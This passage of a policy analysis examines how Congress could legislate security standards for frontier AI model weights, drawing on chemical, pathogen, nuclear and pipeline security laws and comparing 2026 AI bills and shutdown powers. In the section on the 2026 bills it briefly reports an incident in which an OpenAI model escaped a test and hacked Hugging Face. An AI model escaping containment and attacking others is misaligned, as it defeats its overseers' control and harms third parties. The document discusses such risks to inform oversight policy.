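The 30-day deadline would be harder to defend, because the lab could show that it was impossible to meet. Commerce could much more easily defend a nine-month schedule for hardening, and individual reviews of the 240 staff instead of a blanket ban. It could also put the staff removals and the enclave work in separate orders, so that a judge who blocked the removals would have no reason to stop the enclave work.

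## Asking Congress for a security law

Much of the illustrative lab's case in court would rest on the argument that Congress never authorized the order. Congress could remove that argument by passing a law requiring labs to protect their model weights. It has passed similar security laws for private companies that hold explosive chemicals, deadly pathogens or nuclear fuel. Several bills on frontier AI circulated in Washington in 2026, but they deal mostly with what a model might do and much less with preventing its theft.

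### What a statute could add

Contracts, export licenses and secrecy orders all depend on a lab wanting something from the government, such as a sale, permission to employ foreigners, or a patent. A statute could instead require anyone who stores the weights of a model above a certain size to protect them. This would include the companies that rent the illustrative lab its two data centers.

The law would need to set a security standard or assign an agency to write one. Congress usually leaves technical rules to an agency, because attackers change their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. The law could also require background checks for everyone with access to the weights. If the law barred some foreign nationals from access, labs that complied would have a defense against discrimination claims.

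Inspections would also be easier to defend in court, because courts are more willing to accept inspections that a statute clearly limits or makes a condition of a license. If Congress required a license to hold the weights of the most capable models, a lab would find it harder to argue that inspections were an unreasonable search or a taking.

Congress could replace the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine with one large enough to matter to a frontier lab, such as a percentage of revenue. It could also choose which court hears challenges, set a deadline for the ruling, and decide whether an order stays in force until the court rules.

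### Chemical plants

In 2006 Congress created a security program for plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Companies had to fill in an online survey if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security used the answers to sort the most dangerous sites into four risk tiers. Companies then wrote a plan for each of those sites to meet 18 performance standards, including ones on access control, theft and background checks.

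The law did not let the department reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, so a plant could choose, for example, between a higher fence and more guards. That flexibility would suit AI labs, because a tight cap on outgoing data is practical for a research group but not for a public chatbot. But the flexibility also made reviews slow. In 2013 GAO estimated that officials might need another seven to nine years to review the backlog of about 3,100 plans.

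Congress never made the program permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program expired that month. Inspectors lost their power to enter about 3,200 high-risk sites, and the government stopped checking new employees against its terrorist watch list. A law on model weights would be safer without an expiry date, because a program that needs renewal can lapse even when almost the whole House votes to extend it.

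### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Universities and companies that hold them must register with the government, keep records of who has access, and accept inspections. Anyone who needs access must first get federal approval, which follows an FBI check of criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law bars some people from access, including fugitives, anyone convicted of a serious crime, and, unless they are permanent US residents, citizens of countries the US lists as state sponsors of terrorism.

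This is a better model for vetting lab staff than a security clearance, because it does not require scientists to be American or to work on a classified contract. The FBI could check all 900 people at the illustrative lab, whereas a clearance requirement would immediately exclude 360 of them.

A records check would still miss most spies, since a foreign intelligence service would look for a recruit with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with the bacterium for years. The government has since required laboratories to keep assessing the reliability of people who work with the most dangerous biological agents. AI labs would need similar ongoing checks.

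### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that a nuclear plant's owner must be able to defeat, and keeps some of the details secret. It also keeps its own inspectors permanently on site. Since 2005 the law has required mock attacks on each plant at least every three years. The equivalent test for an AI lab would be to hire skilled hackers to try to copy a dummy weights file.

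The testers need to be independent. The nuclear industry's trade group once hired mock attackers from a company that also guarded about half of the plants, and GAO questioned whether the attackers could be independent.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, draws on nuclear and biological safety. Within six months, federal agencies would publish AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

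However, one part of the nuclear rules would not work for AI. Plant owners do not have to prepare for attacks by "an enemy of the United States," including a foreign government, because national defense is the government's job. Foreign governments are the most worrying potential thieves of model weights, so the same exemption would defeat much of the purpose of an AI security law. Congress would have to decide how much of that threat a private company must handle at its own expense. For example, it might require the labs to reach SL4 and require the government to supply the encryption equipment and intelligence the labs would need to reach SL5.

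### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 criminals infected the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and many gas stations ran out. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport checkpoints, had relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. Within about three weeks the TSA ordered the operators of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for gaps in their defenses.

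TSA could act this quickly because Congress had let it issue emergency security directives without public comment. A directive can last more than 90 days only if a board of senior officials ratifies it, which provides some check on the agency.

A second directive, in July 2021, required specific technical measures. Operators complained that many did not suit the systems that run pumps and valves, and a year later TSA let companies choose how to meet the goals it set. It did not propose permanent regulations until November 2024.

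An agency with the power over labs that the TSA has over pipelines could order basic protections within weeks. Colonial Pipeline had fuel flowing again within a week of its 2021 ransomware attack, but a lab cannot get stolen weights back, so Congress would have to grant this power before a theft.

### Two laws that already mention weights

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a lab can comply by following a framework that requires little security.

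In its defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, and to put them into contracts. This is the closest Congress has come to ordering a security standard for model weights, but a lab can avoid the requirements by not selling to the Pentagon.

### The bills of 2026

The main bills appeared after an incident in July, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one of them as a direct response. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include language on containing models. The incident helps explain why the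 bills concentrate on models that get out of control.

| Proposal | Main backers | Main duties for a lab | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Publish a safety framework, hire outside auditors, report incidents | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | Outside verification, but no binding federal safety standards | The government can block dangerous models |
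| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | Commerce can block a release or issue an emergency halting order |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | The government can refuse approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Lieu (D) and others from both parties | Be able to shut a model down | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
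| Senate negotiators' draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Design products to prevent catastrophes | The government can block certain unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Undergo periodic outside evaluations | The government can block a model only for a few kinds of imminent catastrophe |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, and ranks SAFE as the strongest. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models. None of the provisions the paper describes sets a standard for storing model weights or requires labs to screen their staff.

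### What the bills do about theft

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the clearest treatment of theft. It defines unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer would have 72 hours to report one, even if it had caused no harm (Canary Institute, *Congress moves at tech pace*, 2026). California's law counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

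An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have gone a little further. It would have required GAO to audit the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also mentions studies of weight and data center security. The sponsors dropped the cybersecurity sections when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Audits and studies would not have forced a lab to improve its security, but they would have given Congress better evidence about whether a mandate was necessary.

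The July bill might still produce a standard. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says a new under secretary for AI security would have to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, which could include protecting the weights. But the Canary Institute notes that auditors would check companies against a standard on catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A lab could argue that theft by a foreign government doesn't meet this definition until somebody uses the stolen model to cause such harm.

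The same version could have weakened existing protections. In some areas, including transparency, it would have overridden SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Labs might then have been free to stop publishing how they secure their weights, unless the new federal requirements covered this. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

SAFE looks like the easiest of these bills to adapt, because it already requires binding federal standards. Congress could add a sentence or two directing the regulator to cover the storage of weights and checks on the people who can read them.

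### Inspectors

SAFE also comes closest to government supervision, since it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models both before internal use and before release. But testing a model's behavior is a different job from that of a security officer who can veto a transfer of the weights.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues for "truly independent" monitors who work within the companies. Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition removes the most obvious incentive to please a lab, but an evaluator that wants repeat business still has a reason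 to be lenient.

The July FRONTIER Act would give its regulator very little power to investigate. The Canary Institute found no authority in the bill to issue subpoenas or demand documents, and no funding. After a theft, officials might know only what the lab chose to put in its report, and they would still need section 705 of the Defense Production Act to learn more.

### Emergency orders and the courts

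The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power. After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and Commerce could renew it only with a fresh finding. The lab would get an expedited hearing, where the government would have to prove its case. PolicyRisk lists civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order, and up to ten years in prison for doing so willfully.

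This power would offer limited protection against theft. Suppose officials learn that hackers are inside the illustrative lab's network, and Commerce orders the lab to stop running its best model. The hackers could still copy the model's two-terabyte file from the lab's servers. To prevent that, officials would want the lab to disconnect the servers and delete extra copies of the file. An order to "restrict" internal use might cover those steps, but a better law would explicitly authorize them.

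The Canary Institute also reads the bill as making this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A lab could cite that clause against an export order or an allocation directive. An official trying to prevent theft might avoid the problem by citing harm to a defense program instead, but the lab's lawyers would argue that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

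The Roll Call article *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate power for the Department of Homeland Security. This is also a power to shut down a model, so it would leave the same gap.

The proposals differ on when a court gets involved. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block a model, after which the company could sue (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a court first (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a later article in The Next Web, October 2026). Requiring a court's approval beforehand better protects companies against a political grudge, which is a reasonable fear given Anthropic's experience over the past year. But waiting for approval would be dangerous during an attempted theft unless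 the judge could rule within hours.

### Supporters and opponents

The biggest dispute is over state law. Technology companies want a single set of federal rules, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that they have lost fights over it in the Senate and in Connecticut. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the July FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

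Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking capabilities of its Mythos model. Her revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, which may well be why Obernolte has not formally joined it, although the two are still talking.

SAFE's sponsors chose a federal minimum from the start. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that "no industry gets to police itself," and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, liked that the bill leaves room for Utah's own rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

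Anthropic called the proposals in its draft "sensible policies," but safety advocates disagreed. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Senate negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz emphasized biological and nuclear threats.

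Little of this reached a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

A narrow law on securing model weights might be easier to pass than any of these bills. It would not have to settle who tests models or what states may regulate, and it would appeal to members of both parties who worry about China. Labs also want to protect their weights from theft, though they would probably fight over the cost and any rules on foreign staff. Companies that publish their weights would want an exemption.

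### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Thune and Cruz will no longer set the Senate's agenda, so their draft is less likely to be the starting point.

The new majority will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump, whose administration prefers voluntary agreements with the labs, could veto whatever passes. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare have only one Republican sponsor in total, on SAFE.

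### How soon a law would bind

If the president signed the July FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027, the new under secretary would have 180 days, until December 28, to write the main rules. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and an office with no budget probably would. If the president signed SAFE on the same day, Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other duties would start 18 months later, on January 1, 2029.

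It is harder to estimate when the other proposals could take effect. A shutdown power like the one in the Kill Switch Act needs little preparation, while MONITOR's regulator would have to hire staff and set criteria before it could approve anything. The Senate negotiators have not published a text.

If the illustrative lab waited for SAFE's standards to take effect and then spent nine months reaching SL4, it would finish in October 2029, more than two years after the signing. Congress could shorten the wait by copying the pipeline approach and letting one agency order simple protections from the day of signing, such as deleting stray copies of the weights and logging everyone who opens them. The agency would work on the permanent standard in the meantime.
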